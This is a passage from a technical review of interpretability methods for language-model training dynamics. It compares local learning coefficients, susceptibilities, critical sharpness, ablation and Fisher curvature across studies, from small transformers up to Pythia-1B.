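Kangaslahti and colleagues say the two main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models are the Hessian directions and the dense checkpoints. They suggest that directions that take less compute might work, but the results with random directions show that such a substitute could miss the late breaks. POLCA also cannot currently monitor a run in progress, because it cannot select which directions to keep until training ends.

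### A curvature reading for large models

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, measure curvature without computing second derivatives. The usual measure is sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Finding it can take hundreds of iterations, and the fast attention code used in large training runs typically cannot compute the second derivatives it requires. Most studies of sharpness have therefore used models with at most around ten million weights.

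Critical sharpness depends instead on how large the next training step could be before the loss went up. Let Δθ be the update direction that the optimiser has already computed, and let η_c be the smallest step size η for which L(θ − ηΔθ) is greater than L(θ). Then

critical sharpness = 2/η_c

The factor of 2 makes critical sharpness equal ordinary curvature in the simplest case, the loss ½μu², whose curvature is μ. A gradient step of size η moves the weight from u to (1 − ημ)u, which raises the loss when ημ exceeds 2. So η_c is 2/μ, and the critical sharpness, 2/η_c, is μ.

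To find η_c, Kalra and colleagues start from a guess and double or halve it until the resulting loss crosses the current loss. They then bisect the interval until its ends differ by about one part in sixteen. This takes five or six forward passes per checkpoint, except that the first measurement may take more because the starting guess may be far off.

For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, where each weight is the squared component of the gradient along the corresponding eigenvector. It therefore can't exceed the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue. The two can also rise at different times. In small image classifiers trained on the full dataset at every step, sharpness rose steadily from early on, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped.

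The agreement was better in language models. In GPT-style transformers, critical sharpness followed the optimiser-adjusted sharpness through the whole learning-rate schedule. Both fell during warm-up, stayed level while the rate was constant, and rose again as the rate decayed. Kalra and colleagues also measured critical sharpness on published checkpoints of OLMo-2, a seven-billion-weight model trained on four trillion tokens. There it fell quickly at the start and rose throughout the rest of training.

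That gives a curvature curve at a scale where the Hessian is very hard to compute, but it seems a poor detector of stages. Kalra and colleagues expected the long rise in OLMo-2 because the learning rate was falling, so the curve may reflect the optimiser's settings more than what the network was learning. Critical sharpness also does not detect degeneracy. It is 100 both for a landscape with curvatures (100, 0, 0, 0) and for one with (100, 100, 100, 100), because flat directions have no slope and get no weight in the average. The exact λ is 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second.

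A relative version measures the loss on one kind of data while stepping in the update direction for another. Kalra and colleagues used it to decide how much general web text to mix into further training on mathematics. Their estimate was about 70 per cent, while in their training runs about 60 per cent gave the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge. Repeating the same few forward passes for many kinds of data during training might also show which data a change affects.

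### What researchers must decide or save beforehand

| Method | What researchers choose | What they store or compute |
|---|---|---|
| Loss by kind of token | the kinds of token | losses on the same tokens at every checkpoint |
| Principal components of per-token losses | a sample of tokens | the same losses |
| Syntax scores | syntactically annotated text and a grammar test | attention patterns and sentence scores |
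| Hidden Markov model | a list of weight statistics | those statistics for many runs, 40 per task in Hu and colleagues' study |
| POLCA | a way of finding directions, clustering settings, and the step after which the loss counts as flat | dense checkpoints, per-token gradients, Hessian eigenvectors |
| Critical sharpness | a batch of data | the update direction and five or six forward passes |

Principal components and POLCA can find a change without labels, which are needed only to interpret it afterwards. They come closest to doing what the LLC is meant to do, which is to detect when something happened without anyone specifying what to look for. Both require saved checkpoints or stored per-token losses, because a log of the average loss can't be split back into its parts.

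Hoogland and colleagues applied one method of this kind, essential dynamics, to networks with LLC estimates. The method closely resembles the analysis by Olsson and colleagues but uses the network's outputs instead of its losses, and they found turns near five of the eight LLC boundaries. The work with hidden Markov models shares only a task, modular addition, with work on the LLC. Hu and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with p = 113, whereas Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC in a different kind of network with p = 53.

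Kangaslahti and colleagues report no LLC estimates for either of their networks. The small language model of Hoogland and colleagues looks practical for comparing POLCA with LLC estimation, since it has about a third as many weights as the addition network and a checkpoint every ten steps. If a POLCA cluster broke near step 8,500, losses and gradients alone would be enough to find the boundary there. If POLCA found breaks at the other boundaries but not at this one, the small dip in the LLC before step 8,500 would be either noise or a change that splitting the loss misses. Repeating both analyses on several seeds could help tell which.

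## Refined learning coefficients and susceptibilities of attention heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained the small language model again with three new random seeds. Some runs had no LM3, the short stage in which the whole-network LLC falls, but in every run the LLCs of one type of attention head began to fall after LM2. Measurements of single heads may therefore be more repeatable than the whole-network curve, and they could show where in the network a change happens, even if the loss curve already shows its timing.

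The baselines to beat are the pattern of positions a head attends to, the curvature of the loss with respect to the head's weights, and the increase in loss when the head is switched off (ablation).

### Restricting the weights and the data

A refined LLC restricts the weights, the data or both. Write v for the weights of the chosen component, u* for all the others, frozen at their checkpoint values, and ℓ′ₙ for the loss on the chosen data. The estimate is

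λ̂ = nβ · ( mean of ℓ′ₙ(u*, v) over sampled v − ℓ′ₙ(u*, v*) )

The sampler also uses the chosen data for its gradient steps, and it drops the part of each step that would move a frozen weight.

Suppose a head has two weights, and the loss near the checkpoint is x₁² + x₂² on general text but only x₁² on code. The head's coefficient is then 1 on general text and 1/2 on code. A lower value on code means that code constrains fewer of the head's weights.

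Distance from a minimum of the loss lowers the learning-coefficient estimate, and changing the data can increase that distance. Training pushes the weights towards a minimum of the loss on the training text, so a checkpoint may be further from a minimum of the loss on code. A gap between the estimates on the two datasets can come from this distance or from a real difference in the learning coefficient. Comparing heads on the same data is somewhat safer.

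### How sixteen curves separate

The model has two layers with eight heads each. Wang and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer. In the first layer, 0:1 and 0:4 attend to the previous token, and 0:5 attends to the current token. In the second layer, 1:6 and 1:7 are the induction heads. The other eleven heads in the model are multigram heads, which mainly help predict common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps between the tokens.

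The researchers assigned these labels without using the LLC. They replaced each head's output with its average over the dataset (mean ablation), collected the thousand tokens whose loss rose most, and checked whether these followed a known pattern, such as a repeated sequence or a closing bracket. They also used attention scores to identify the previous-token and induction heads.

The weight-refined LLC curves of all the heads look alike early in training and then diverge. Clustering the curves by shape and height gave groups that match the labels. In the second layer, four clustering algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. There are 28 ways to pick two heads out of eight, so a random split of this size would match about 4 per cent of the time. When set to produce more groups, the algorithms paired 1:3 with 1:5, the two heads in that layer that specialise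 in closing brackets and similar constructions.

The clusters match the head types less well in the first layer. When the algorithms split that layer in two, they grouped the multigram head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by looking at the results, because the standard scores for cluster quality did not work well with only eight curves per layer. Clusters fitted to the original run mostly carried over to the new seeds, though in one seed a previous-token head was grouped with the current-token heads.

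Among second-layer heads, the LLC ended higher in those that had memorised more multigrams and lower in the induction heads, which follow a simple rule. This fits the idea that the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a head's weights.

### Two induction heads that differ on code

On general text, the two induction heads have nearly identical final LLCs, but on code, the LLC of head 1:6 is much higher. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that 1:6 specialises in the kinds of repetition common in code. They then ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For 1:6, these more often involved punctuation and special characters.

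This is a good example of added information about location. Neither the weight-refined LLC on ordinary text nor a label such as "induction head" could distinguish the two heads. But the ablation that confirmed the difference could also have found it, because ablating each head and recording the rise in loss separately for code and prose would give two numbers per head without sampling any weights.

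The LLC on code also peaks several thousand steps later for 1:6 than for 1:7. To check that the heads form at different times, the researchers ablated each in turn and measured the remaining network's in-context learning score. In both cases, the score dropped when the other head's LLC peaked. This agreement supports the refined LLC, but the check gives the same order of events using only per-token losses and an ablation.

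### The multigram circuit

The most original finding came from asking what a two-layer network does that a one-layer network cannot. The two networks behave alike until about LM3. Wang and colleagues suspected that heads in different layers then begin to cooperate on more complex multigrams, displacing simpler ones learned earlier.

One test of whether attention heads in a two-layer network lose information about simple patterns used the predictions of a trained one-layer transformer as the data for a refined LLC. The loss was the KL divergence between the one-layer model's predictions and those of the two-layer network. A head that holds information about simple patterns should have a high LLC on this target, and its LLC should fall when it loses that information.

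Early in training, the heads' LLCs on this target and on ordinary text were similar. They diverged from about LM3, and some heads' LLCs on the one-layer target fell much more than others' did. The larger drop was expected for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, because they had taken on new roles. The first-layer multigram heads also showed it, which was surprising because ablation indicated that they handled multigrams throughout training. The researchers hypothesized that these heads had begun to pass information to multigram heads in the second layer.

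Three other methods supported it:

- Ablating 0:7 at step 8,500 mainly hurt simple sequences such as those that complete "transient" and "transformation". At the end of training, it hurt closing brackets, the speciality of 1:5 in the second layer.
- Wang and colleagues ablated the first-layer multigram heads only as inputs to 1:5 and left their other effects intact. This technique, path patching, raised the loss on nested brackets from about the predicted time. For brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training.
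- The connection scores between heads, computed from the weight matrices, rose together for all pairs of first-layer and second-layer multigram heads during LM4.

The resulting multigram circuit had not been described before, so it is one answer to the complaint that the LLC only rediscovers known changes. It is harder to say how much the refined LLC contributed to the discovery. The idea of comparing the network with a one-layer model came first, and the researchers could have used that model to ablate each head at every checkpoint and measure how much further the network's predictions moved from the one-layer model's. Someone could also plot the connection scores for all pairs of heads across the two layers, since there are only 64, and the joint rise among multigram heads should stand out. However, the refined LLC did draw attention to the first-layer multigram heads, which nobody had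 suspected of changing roles.

### What ablation and curvature show for the same heads

Wang and colleagues compared their measurements of the same sixteen heads with simpler ones throughout training. They tried three kinds of ablation, which set a head's output to zero, to its average, or to its value on a different text (resampling). They also estimated the Hessian trace for the whole network and for each head's weights.

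| | Refined LLC | Ablation | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | separate group | scores rise during LM4 | plateau lasts longer than for other heads |
| Current-token head | separate | separate, with a peak in LM4 | separate by its size |
| Induction head 1:7 | separate from multigram heads | clear rise in LM4 | later peak than other heads |
| Induction head 1:6 | separate from multigram heads | less distinct | resembles the multigram heads |
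| Multigram head 0:0 | higher than its type, with a similar shape | clearly unusual until LM5 | peaks with its type |
| Final order of the heads | – | very close to the LLC order (resampling) | similar to the LLC order |

Most of the differentiation would have been visible without the refined LLC. Ablation separates the same types of heads except for 1:6, and it shows more clearly that 0:0 starts out as a head that attends to spaces. Resampling ablations would also have been enough to rank the heads at the end of training. The refined LLC's advantages are that it clearly separates 1:6 and produces cleaner curves, especially compared with the Hessian trace, where Wang and colleagues found it hard to tell peaks from noise.

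Even this advantage depends partly on judgement, because the researchers ran the clustering algorithms on the refined LLC curves but assessed the ablation and trace curves by eye. Running the same algorithms on all three sets of curves would be a fairer comparison. The researchers also did not include the norm of each head's weights, which is even easier to compute than an ablation.

The study supplies the whole-network Hessian comparison that was missing for the language model. The trace detects the boundaries after LM1 and LM3 but not the one after LM2, and it keeps rising after LM4, when the LLC levels off. An outline in the appendix says the LLC "consistently outperforms" Hessian-based measures, but the detailed discussion reports only tentative evidence that refined LLCs provide information beyond the trace.

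The Hessian rank would have been the more informative control, because λ is at least half the rank and equals half the rank in simple cases. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the rank and consider the result inconclusive. One reason may be that they counted only eigenvalues above a threshold, which was 500 in one version. With their sampling settings, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the quadratic formula from earlier implies that a direction makes half its full contribution to the LLC once its curvature reaches 6.7. The rank estimate may therefore have left out most of the directions that the LLC estimate counts.

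### The susceptibility formula

A refined LLC needs a separate sampling run for every kind of data. Susceptibilities can go down to a single token in its context, using the same samples for all tokens. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility of a component C to a token y that follows a context x as

χ = −Cov( φ_C , ℓ_xy − L )

Here φ_C is the rise in the average loss when the weights of C move away from the checkpoint and all others stay fixed. ℓ_xy is the loss on the token y in the context x, and L is the average loss. The covariance is taken over weights sampled near the checkpoint. Up to a constant factor, χ is the rate at which the posterior average of φ_C would change if this token became slightly more common in the data.

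Take three samples in which only one head moves. The average loss at the checkpoint is 3.00.

| Sample | φ | Average loss | Loss on token A | Loss on token B | Loss on token C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 3.01 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

For token A, the differences ℓ − L are −2.01, −1.83 and −1.65. They deviate from their mean by −0.18, 0 and 0.18, while φ deviates from its own mean by −0.02, 0 and 0.02. The products of these paired deviations average 0.0024, and χ is the negative of that average, −0.0024. For token B, the same steps give χ = +0.0016.

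A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the network's overall loss also raise the loss on this token. Baker and colleagues call this expression, because the head seems to help predict the token. A positive value means that changes that raise the overall loss lower the loss on this token, which they call suppression. Token C has a value of +0.0003 even though the head has no effect on it, because its loss did not rise with the average. This offset is the same for every token, and they remove it by subtracting each head's mean.

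The susceptibility therefore depends on per-token losses, but at the sampled weights, not at the checkpoint. Two tokens with exactly the same loss at the checkpoint could still have susceptibilities of opposite sign. A plot of per-token loss over training has one value per token at each checkpoint, and it doesn't show how that value would respond to a change in one head.

### Separating the induction heads

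Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities in the same small language model for 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets, including code, patents and legal texts. For each layer, they arranged the susceptibilities in a table with one row per token and one column per head, then applied principal component analysis. They call this method structural inference.

The second component separates the induction circuit from the other heads. In the first layer, the previous-token and current-token heads have positive loadings and the other five have negative ones. In the second layer, only the two induction heads have positive loadings. Among tokens, the component contrasts repeated sequences with word endings. Baker and colleagues conclude that the circuit expresses repeated sequences while the other heads suppress them.

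The division was the same in all four training runs, although different heads had these roles in different runs. The overall sign of a component is arbitrary, so if each head's sign were random, the chance of the right division in one layer of one run would be 1 in 128. The right division appeared in both layers of all four runs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The result depends on how the circuit is defined and how the data are grouped. The researchers count the current-token head as part of the induction circuit, whereas the textbook circuit consists of previous-token heads and induction heads. The division is also clean only when each layer has its own table. When the researchers later combined all sixteen heads in one table, the loadings mainly separated the layers, and the circuit's heads stood out within each layer.

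The third component is linked to closing brackets. The five heads with positive loadings include the three bracket heads identified in the earlier ablations, but the role of head 1:4 is unclear.

Attention scores on random repeated sequences identify induction heads in a few forward passes, so finding these heads doesn't require susceptibilities. The advantage of structural inference is that it doesn't require specifying repeated sequences beforehand. Researchers could easily build an ablation baseline with the same advantage by switching off each head in turn, recording the change in loss for every token, and applying principal component analysis to the resulting table. Comparing this table with the table of susceptibilities would show whether sampling the weights improves on switching heads off.

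### What the dominant component reflects

The components that identify circuits explain very little of the variance in the susceptibility table. The first component explains 95.34 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99.14 per cent in the second, where the component with the induction heads explains only 0.39 per cent. If all pairs of second-layer heads were equally correlated, a share of 99.14 per cent would mean a correlation of 0.99, so for most purposes the eight heads give the same measurements.

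The first component is positive for word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, and negative for word starts and spaces. Baker and colleagues interpret it as word segmentation, the division of a stream of tokens into words. They also checked whether susceptibilities duplicate simpler measurements, and found very small correlations with per-token loss and with the change in loss after zero ablation. Since the first component accounts for nearly all of a head's susceptibilities, the small correlation with per-token loss is good evidence that the component is not just the loss at the checkpoint. However, the published plots cover a few heads and datasets and might not reveal a curved relationship.

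A different shared quantity may explain it. In the estimator that Baker and colleagues implemented, not all samples come from the same run. Write d for ℓ_xy − L, A_head for an average over samples in which only the head moves, and A_all for an average over samples in which the whole network moves. The estimate is

−A_head[φ·d] + A_head[φ] · A_all[d]

which one can rewrite as

−Cov_head(φ, d) + A_head[φ] · ( A_all[d] − A_head[d] )

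The first term is the covariance from the worked example. The second term contains A_all[d], which is the same for every head. In the example, A_head[φ] is 0.03 and A_head[d] for token A is −1.83. Suppose moving the whole network raises the average loss to 3.5 and the loss on token A to 2.5, so that A_all[d] is −1. The second term is then about +0.025, which is ten times the size of the covariance and has the opposite sign.

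The published numbers suggest that this happens in practice. For head 0:0 on code, per-token susceptibilities average about 1.9 in size. Each is a covariance, so it cannot exceed the standard deviation of the average loss times that of the token's loss. Even if moving this one head gave the average loss a standard deviation of 0.5, the loss on a typical token would need a standard deviation of almost 4.

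If the second term dominates, the first component largely measures how much more a token's loss rises than the average when the whole network is disturbed. That would fit the component's signs. A trained network predicts word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets well, so a disturbance can raise the loss more on those tokens. Word starts are already hard to predict, and a damaged network that falls back on token frequencies would still predict spaces reasonably well. Adding random noise to all the weights and recording the rise in each token's loss would test this explanation. If the rise closely followed the first component, one could obtain the component without head-by-head sampling.

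This objection does not affect the separation of the induction heads, because the second component is uncorrelated with the first. But it does mean that the low correlations with ablation do not show that the part of the signal that locates circuits is new. In the second layer, everything outside the first component makes up 0.86 per cent of the variance. If ablation captured that remainder perfectly and had nothing in common with the first component, its correlation with the full susceptibility would still be only √0.0086, or about 0.09, which would look negligible in a plot. In the first layer it would be about 0.22. To show that the part that locates circuits is new, researchers would have to remove the first component and compare the rest with ablation.

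A head can also stand out on one dataset partly because a single token is common there. Spaces are about a quarter of the tokens in the code sample, and they contribute roughly ten times as much to the total negative susceptibility as the next-largest contributor. Baker and colleagues examined why head 0:1 has an unusually low susceptibility on code, and found that spaces account for about a third of the difference in negative susceptibility between it and 0:0.

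Token frequency and identity cannot fully explain per-token susceptibilities, though. In scientific papers, head 0:0's susceptibilities for the token "to" form two clusters, positive where "to" is an English word and negative where it is part of a mathematical typesetting command. The token's frequency is the same in both cases, so context must matter. Per-token susceptibilities also tend to increase with context length, especially for the second-layer multigram heads. The published sanity checks do not include a regression on token frequency, which would show how much variation is left for context to explain.

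### An embryology of the network

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tracked the susceptibilities of all sixteen heads through training. Each token in its context has one susceptibility per head, which makes it a point in sixteen-dimensional space. The researchers plotted these points with UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional data while trying to keep neighbours together, and compared the plots to an embryo gradually developing a body plan.

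The first component makes the cloud long and thin at every checkpoint. It explains 98.81 per cent of the variance at step 900 and 95.19 per cent at the end, so the remaining share rises from 1.19 to 4.81 per cent. At step 900 the network's predictions are close to bigram statistics, and tokens of different kinds are still mixed in the plot. The dominant component is therefore present before the network has an induction circuit, which is another reason not to interpret it as evidence of specialised heads. The growth of the remaining share is a better sign that the heads are becoming different from each other.

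Repeated sequences separate from the other tokens between steps 9,000 and 17,500, and the cloud thickens in that direction. Over the same period, the second component's share of the variance among repeated sequences rises from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. This timing matches the attention scores and the in-context learning score, which change mostly during LM4. The average susceptibility to repeated sequences starts rising slowly around step 2,000, at about the same time as the connection score, so susceptibilities add little information about when this circuit forms.

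The embryology study's most interesting result is a structure that researchers had not noticed in earlier work on this model. Some spaces, line breaks and tabs leave the main cloud during LM2 and LM3 and later form an appendage called the spacing fin. The further out along the fin a token lies, the more spacing tokens come before it, up to several hundred. The susceptibilities appear to involve many heads, so no small circuit stands out.

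Wang and colleagues suggest that the network learns to distinguish spacing tokens and to count them, though they acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the mechanism. The drawing is better evidence for the first claim than for the second. Another space is much easier to predict after twenty spaces in a row than after one, so a measurement that depends on predictability would change steadily along a run of spaces even if the network were not counting them. A stronger test would use text in which the number of spaces determines what follows, such as indented code, and check whether the network predicts the end of the run at the right place.

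A metric that takes less compute might also have found the fin. If someone grouped spaces by the number of spaces before them and plotted each group's loss, the losses should differ during training. But someone would first have had to think of grouping them that way. A plot made from per-token losses or ablation scores could show whether the fin appears without sampling weights, but the main text doesn't include one. The fin's appearance also depends on the tokenizer, which often gives single spaces their own token.

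The spacing fin, like the multigram circuit, is evidence that these measurements can suggest something to investigate that nobody had listed in advance. The evidence for the multigram circuit is stronger, because ablations and path patching confirmed that its heads work together.

### Choosing training data from susceptibilities

If susceptibilities contain information about how a circuit forms, it should be possible to use them to change the circuit. *Patterning* tests this by turning the measurement around. Let μ be a list of posterior averages, one for each component, and let h describe how much weight each kind of data has in training. For small changes,

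dμ = χ dh

where χ is now the whole table of susceptibilities. To obtain a desired change dμ, one solves for the smallest change in the data that should produce it. If the target is one principal component of the heads, the solution is to change the weight of the tokens along the matching component of the data.

The first experiment targeted the induction circuit. The researchers took tokens with large negative values on the second component and multiplied their loss during training by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four networks from scratch with each setting.

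| Weight of the selected tokens | Induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | almost entirely absent |
| 1 (ordinary training) | usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | earlier and stronger than in ordinary training |
| 4 | earlier and stronger, often three |

The prediction succeeded, and the test was independent of the method that selected the tokens, because the scores for induction heads come from attention patterns rather than susceptibilities.

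It is still a weak test of whether susceptibilities add anything. In the published example, the tokens with the strongest susceptibilities are rare biological terms, and only from their second appearance onwards. Marking every token that repeats an unusual pair from earlier in the text would select much the same tokens. If training ignores the loss on repeated sequences, the network gets little training signal for learning to continue them. The main experiment compares different weights for the same tokens. A comparison with an equal number of tokens chosen by the repetition rule, or by how much their loss falls during LM4, would show whether the susceptibilities selected better ones.

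In the second experiment, a harder case for loss-based methods, small transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as correct or incorrect. A network could learn to do this with Nested, an algorithm that checks that every parenthesis closes properly, or with Equal-Count, which only compares the number of opening and closing parentheses. The training data contained no strings such as "())(", on which the two disagree, so both algorithms classify every training example correctly. Only testing a network on the missing strings shows which algorithm it has learned.

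The researchers measured how giving each training example more weight would change the LLC of networks with each algorithm. In theory, giving more weight to examples that raise the LLC of Equal-Count more than that of Nested should favour Nested. The examples with the largest differences were of two recognisable kinds. "Almost nested" strings, which would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end, raise the LLC of Nested. "Almost equal" strings, which have nearly equal counts but in which closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for most of the string, were expected to raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

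The researchers then generated more strings of each kind, added them to the training data, and trained 100 networks on each version.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the missing strings | Effect on the LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 | rises for Nested, hardly changes for Equal-Count, as predicted |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 | falls for both, most for Nested, contrary to the prediction |

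Accuracy near 1 means that a network uses Nested, and accuracy near 0 means that it uses Equal-Count. With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With more "almost equal" strings, the balance shifted towards Nested, as intended. The theory correctly predicted the outcome but not the mechanism, since the LLC of Equal-Count did not rise. *Patterning* suggests that the change in the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes very small ones.

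This is the best evidence that susceptibilities contain usable information beyond the training loss curve, which approaches zero for both algorithms. However, a metric that takes less compute might provide the same information. Networks that classify an example correctly can still differ slightly in their loss on it, depending on how confident they are. One could rank the training examples by the difference in loss between Nested and Equal-Count networks and check whether the same two kinds of string rank highest. Both rankings require networks that already use each algorithm, and the researchers identified those by testing them on the missing strings. Researchers can therefore use the method to steer later training runs, but they did not use it to discover from the training data alone that there were two algorithms to choose between.

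*Patterning* also reports experiments in which changing the training data stunted the spacing fin and grew a similar one for delimiters. These experiments show that the fin responds to training, but not whether the network counts spaces.

### Clusters in a larger model

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved on to Pythia-14M, a published language model with roughly four times as many weights. They grouped tokens by their susceptibilities and found 510 interpretable clusters, including grammatical patterns, parts of code and mathematical notation. They argue on theoretical grounds that tokens have similar susceptibilities when they follow their contexts for similar reasons.

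Half of the clusters match features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's internal activations as a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. Sparse autoencoders don't require sampling the model's weights, so the match is good evidence that the clusters are not artefacts of the sampler. It also means that another method can find structure similar to that half of the clusters. *Patterning* adds that the features came from the larger Pythia-70M, so some mismatches may only reflect differences between the two models.

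The other half could contain patterns that sparse autoencoders miss, or clusters that are easy to name but unimportant to the model. Interpretability alone can't distinguish these cases, because tokens grouped by spelling or frequency would often be easy to name too. Kangaslahti and colleagues got only two groups from plain loss curves on Wikipedia text, so 510 clusters is far more detailed if the two methods behave similarly on the same network. Splitting the loss by direction also gave many interpretable clusters, and testing that method on Pythia-14M would be the most useful comparison. To test whether the clusters identify parts of the network that matter for those predictions, one could ablate the heads with the strongest susceptibilities for a cluster and check whether the loss rises more on its tokens than on others of the same frequency.

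## A billion-parameter model with curvature as the control

The refined-LLC study of attention heads compared its estimates with curvature in a network of about three million weights, and relied on visual inspection of the curvature curves. Ji and colleagues made a much stricter comparison in Pythia-1B, a published language model with about a billion weights. They worked out how much of the learning-coefficient estimate comes from curvature alone, then checked both the full estimate and the curvature part against a circuit they had identified by other means.

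### A circuit found without geometry

Pythia-1B has 144 components across 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, a block that processes each position in the text separately. Its developers released 154 checkpoints, most 1,000 steps apart, with a few closer together at the start. Ji and colleagues used six of these to choose their settings and the other 148 for their statistics.

In the task, the model reads a string of nested brackets of four types and predicts the next closing bracket, which must match the most recent bracket still open. A program would solve this with a stack, a running list of the open brackets, so researchers know the correct value of every intermediate quantity. Pythia-1B learns the task only partly, getting 59.5 per cent of the closing brackets right at the end of training. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal at that point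 too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86 per cent of the time.

Ji and colleagues searched for the circuit by switching components off, patching single paths between them, and training linear probes (simple classifiers that predict a quantity from the network's activations). They assigned 26 components to five stages. The first stage encodes the current bracket, the second updates the stack, the third reads which type of bracket is due, the fourth maps that type to a closing bracket, and the fifth adjusts the final prediction. As a check, they removed the directions that carry the stack from the eight components that write it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

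### Samples that preserve the predictions

For the geometric measurement, Ji and colleagues took one component at a time, drew 128 random directions in its weights and moved the weights both ways along each one, to several distances. They measured distance in multiples of the typical size of a weight in the same matrix, so a radius of 0.1 moves weights by about a tenth of their size. They counted a sample only if the network's predictions differed from the checkpoint's by a KL divergence of at most 0.02, its loss by at most 0.1 and its accuracy by at most two percentage points.

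They then scored every sample by both its actual KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions and the quadratic approximation ½uᵀFu, where u is the displacement and F is the component's Fisher information matrix. Any difference between the two scores is information that curvature does not capture.

| Radius | Component–checkpoint pairs with every sample inside the limits | Median gap between actual and quadratic score |
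|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 88.5% | 0.65% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 9.8% |

So where the samples preserve the predictions, the learning-coefficient estimate is a function of curvature to within about one per cent.

That function need not be the trace, however. By the quadratic formula from earlier, the estimate is proportional to the trace when τr² is small and counts constrained directions when τr² is large. Ji and colleagues calculated the spread of Fisher eigenvalues for every component at every checkpoint, which let them evaluate the formula at any setting. Up to a τr² of about 10, the estimate was a multiple of the trace. When they ran a properly converging sampler on the final checkpoint at that setting, its estimates ranked the 144 components almost exactly as the trace did (rank correlation 0.997). Anyone using such settings could compute the trace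 instead without losing information.

At a τr² of a million, the median estimate was only 4 per cent of what the trace would predict, because the steep directions had already reached their maximum contribution of one half each. Ji and colleagues call this estimate the large-temperature count, although τ is an inverse temperature. The count never levelled off. Each of the last two tenfold increases in τr² up to a million multiplied it by about four, and it grew even faster beyond that. The eigenvalues decrease gradually, with no gap between constrained and free directions, much as Vaintrob's criticism would suggest.

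### Do geometry and causal effect change together?

For the comparison, Ji and colleagues measured each component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and recording the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. They did this for every component at every checkpoint, on the same strings as the geometric measurements.

Two curves can rise together over training only because both follow the loss, so the researchers used partial rank correlations. They ranked each series over the checkpoints, used linear regression to remove what the control variables could predict, and correlated the residuals. The controls were the network's loss on the closing brackets, the scale of the weights and the training step. They did not control for the gradient norm or per-token loss on ordinary text.

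In the table, "levels" compares values across checkpoints and "changes" compares the steps from one checkpoint to the next. Gain Fisher is the Fisher information for scaling a component's whole output slightly up or down. For the count and the gain Fisher, the analysis also controlled for the Fisher trace. All entries are medians over components.

| | Fisher trace | Count at τr² = 10⁶ | Gain Fisher |
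|---|---|---|---|
| Levels, all 144 components | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Changes, all 144 components | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Changes, 26 circuit components | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Changes, other 118 components | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Changes, against the population-median ablation effect | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The main result is the correlation of 0.51 for changes in the Fisher trace. The correlation was positive for 97 per cent of components, and a second set of strings gave similar associations on the 33 components tested. For levels rather than changes, controlling for loss, weight scale and time reduced the correlation from 0.59 to 0.15, so those three variables explained most of the apparent agreement between the two curves.

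The last row makes the 0.51 correlation look less useful for locating a change. A component's Fisher trace followed the population-median ablation effect about as well as it followed the effect of ablating that component. Its correlation with the ablation effect of a randomly chosen other component was 0.26. The trace therefore contains some component-specific information, but it mostly indicates when the whole network becomes more or less sensitive.

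The Fisher trace is a curvature measure that needs no Langevin sampling, so a good score for it doesn't favour the LLC over simpler metrics. The count of constrained directions is more relevant to the dispute. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in causal effect after controlling for the trace, task loss, weight scale and training step, and this association was mostly specific to the component. I think this is the best evidence at this scale that the count adds information to those metrics. But at a τr² of 1,000 the same correlation was only 0.10, so the result depends on measuring at a very fine resolution. The correlation is also between changes over the same interval, so it doesn't show that the count can predict later changes in causal effect.

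### The count misses a growing circuit

The count correlated only weakly with changes in the causal effect of circuit components (0.09, compared with 0.47 for the other components). This difference held within heads and within MLPs.

Ji and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how many directions a component constrains from how strongly it constrains them. Suppose a component adds sθ to the output, θ is 1 at the checkpoint, and the divergence from the checkpoint's predictions is ½s²(θ − 1)². The component constrains one direction, so λ is 1/2 for any nonzero s. Setting θ to zero raises the divergence to s²/2, which is 0.5 when s is 1 and 4.5 when s is 3. Increasing s from 1 to 3 therefore makes both the component's importance and its curvature nine times as large but leaves λ unchanged. They conclude that a circuit component's influence grows mainly along directions that were already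 constrained.

λ is insensitive to scale, which was one of its theoretical attractions but is a handicap here. Someone monitoring a model would presumably want to know that an existing circuit was gaining influence, but λ would barely change as this happened.

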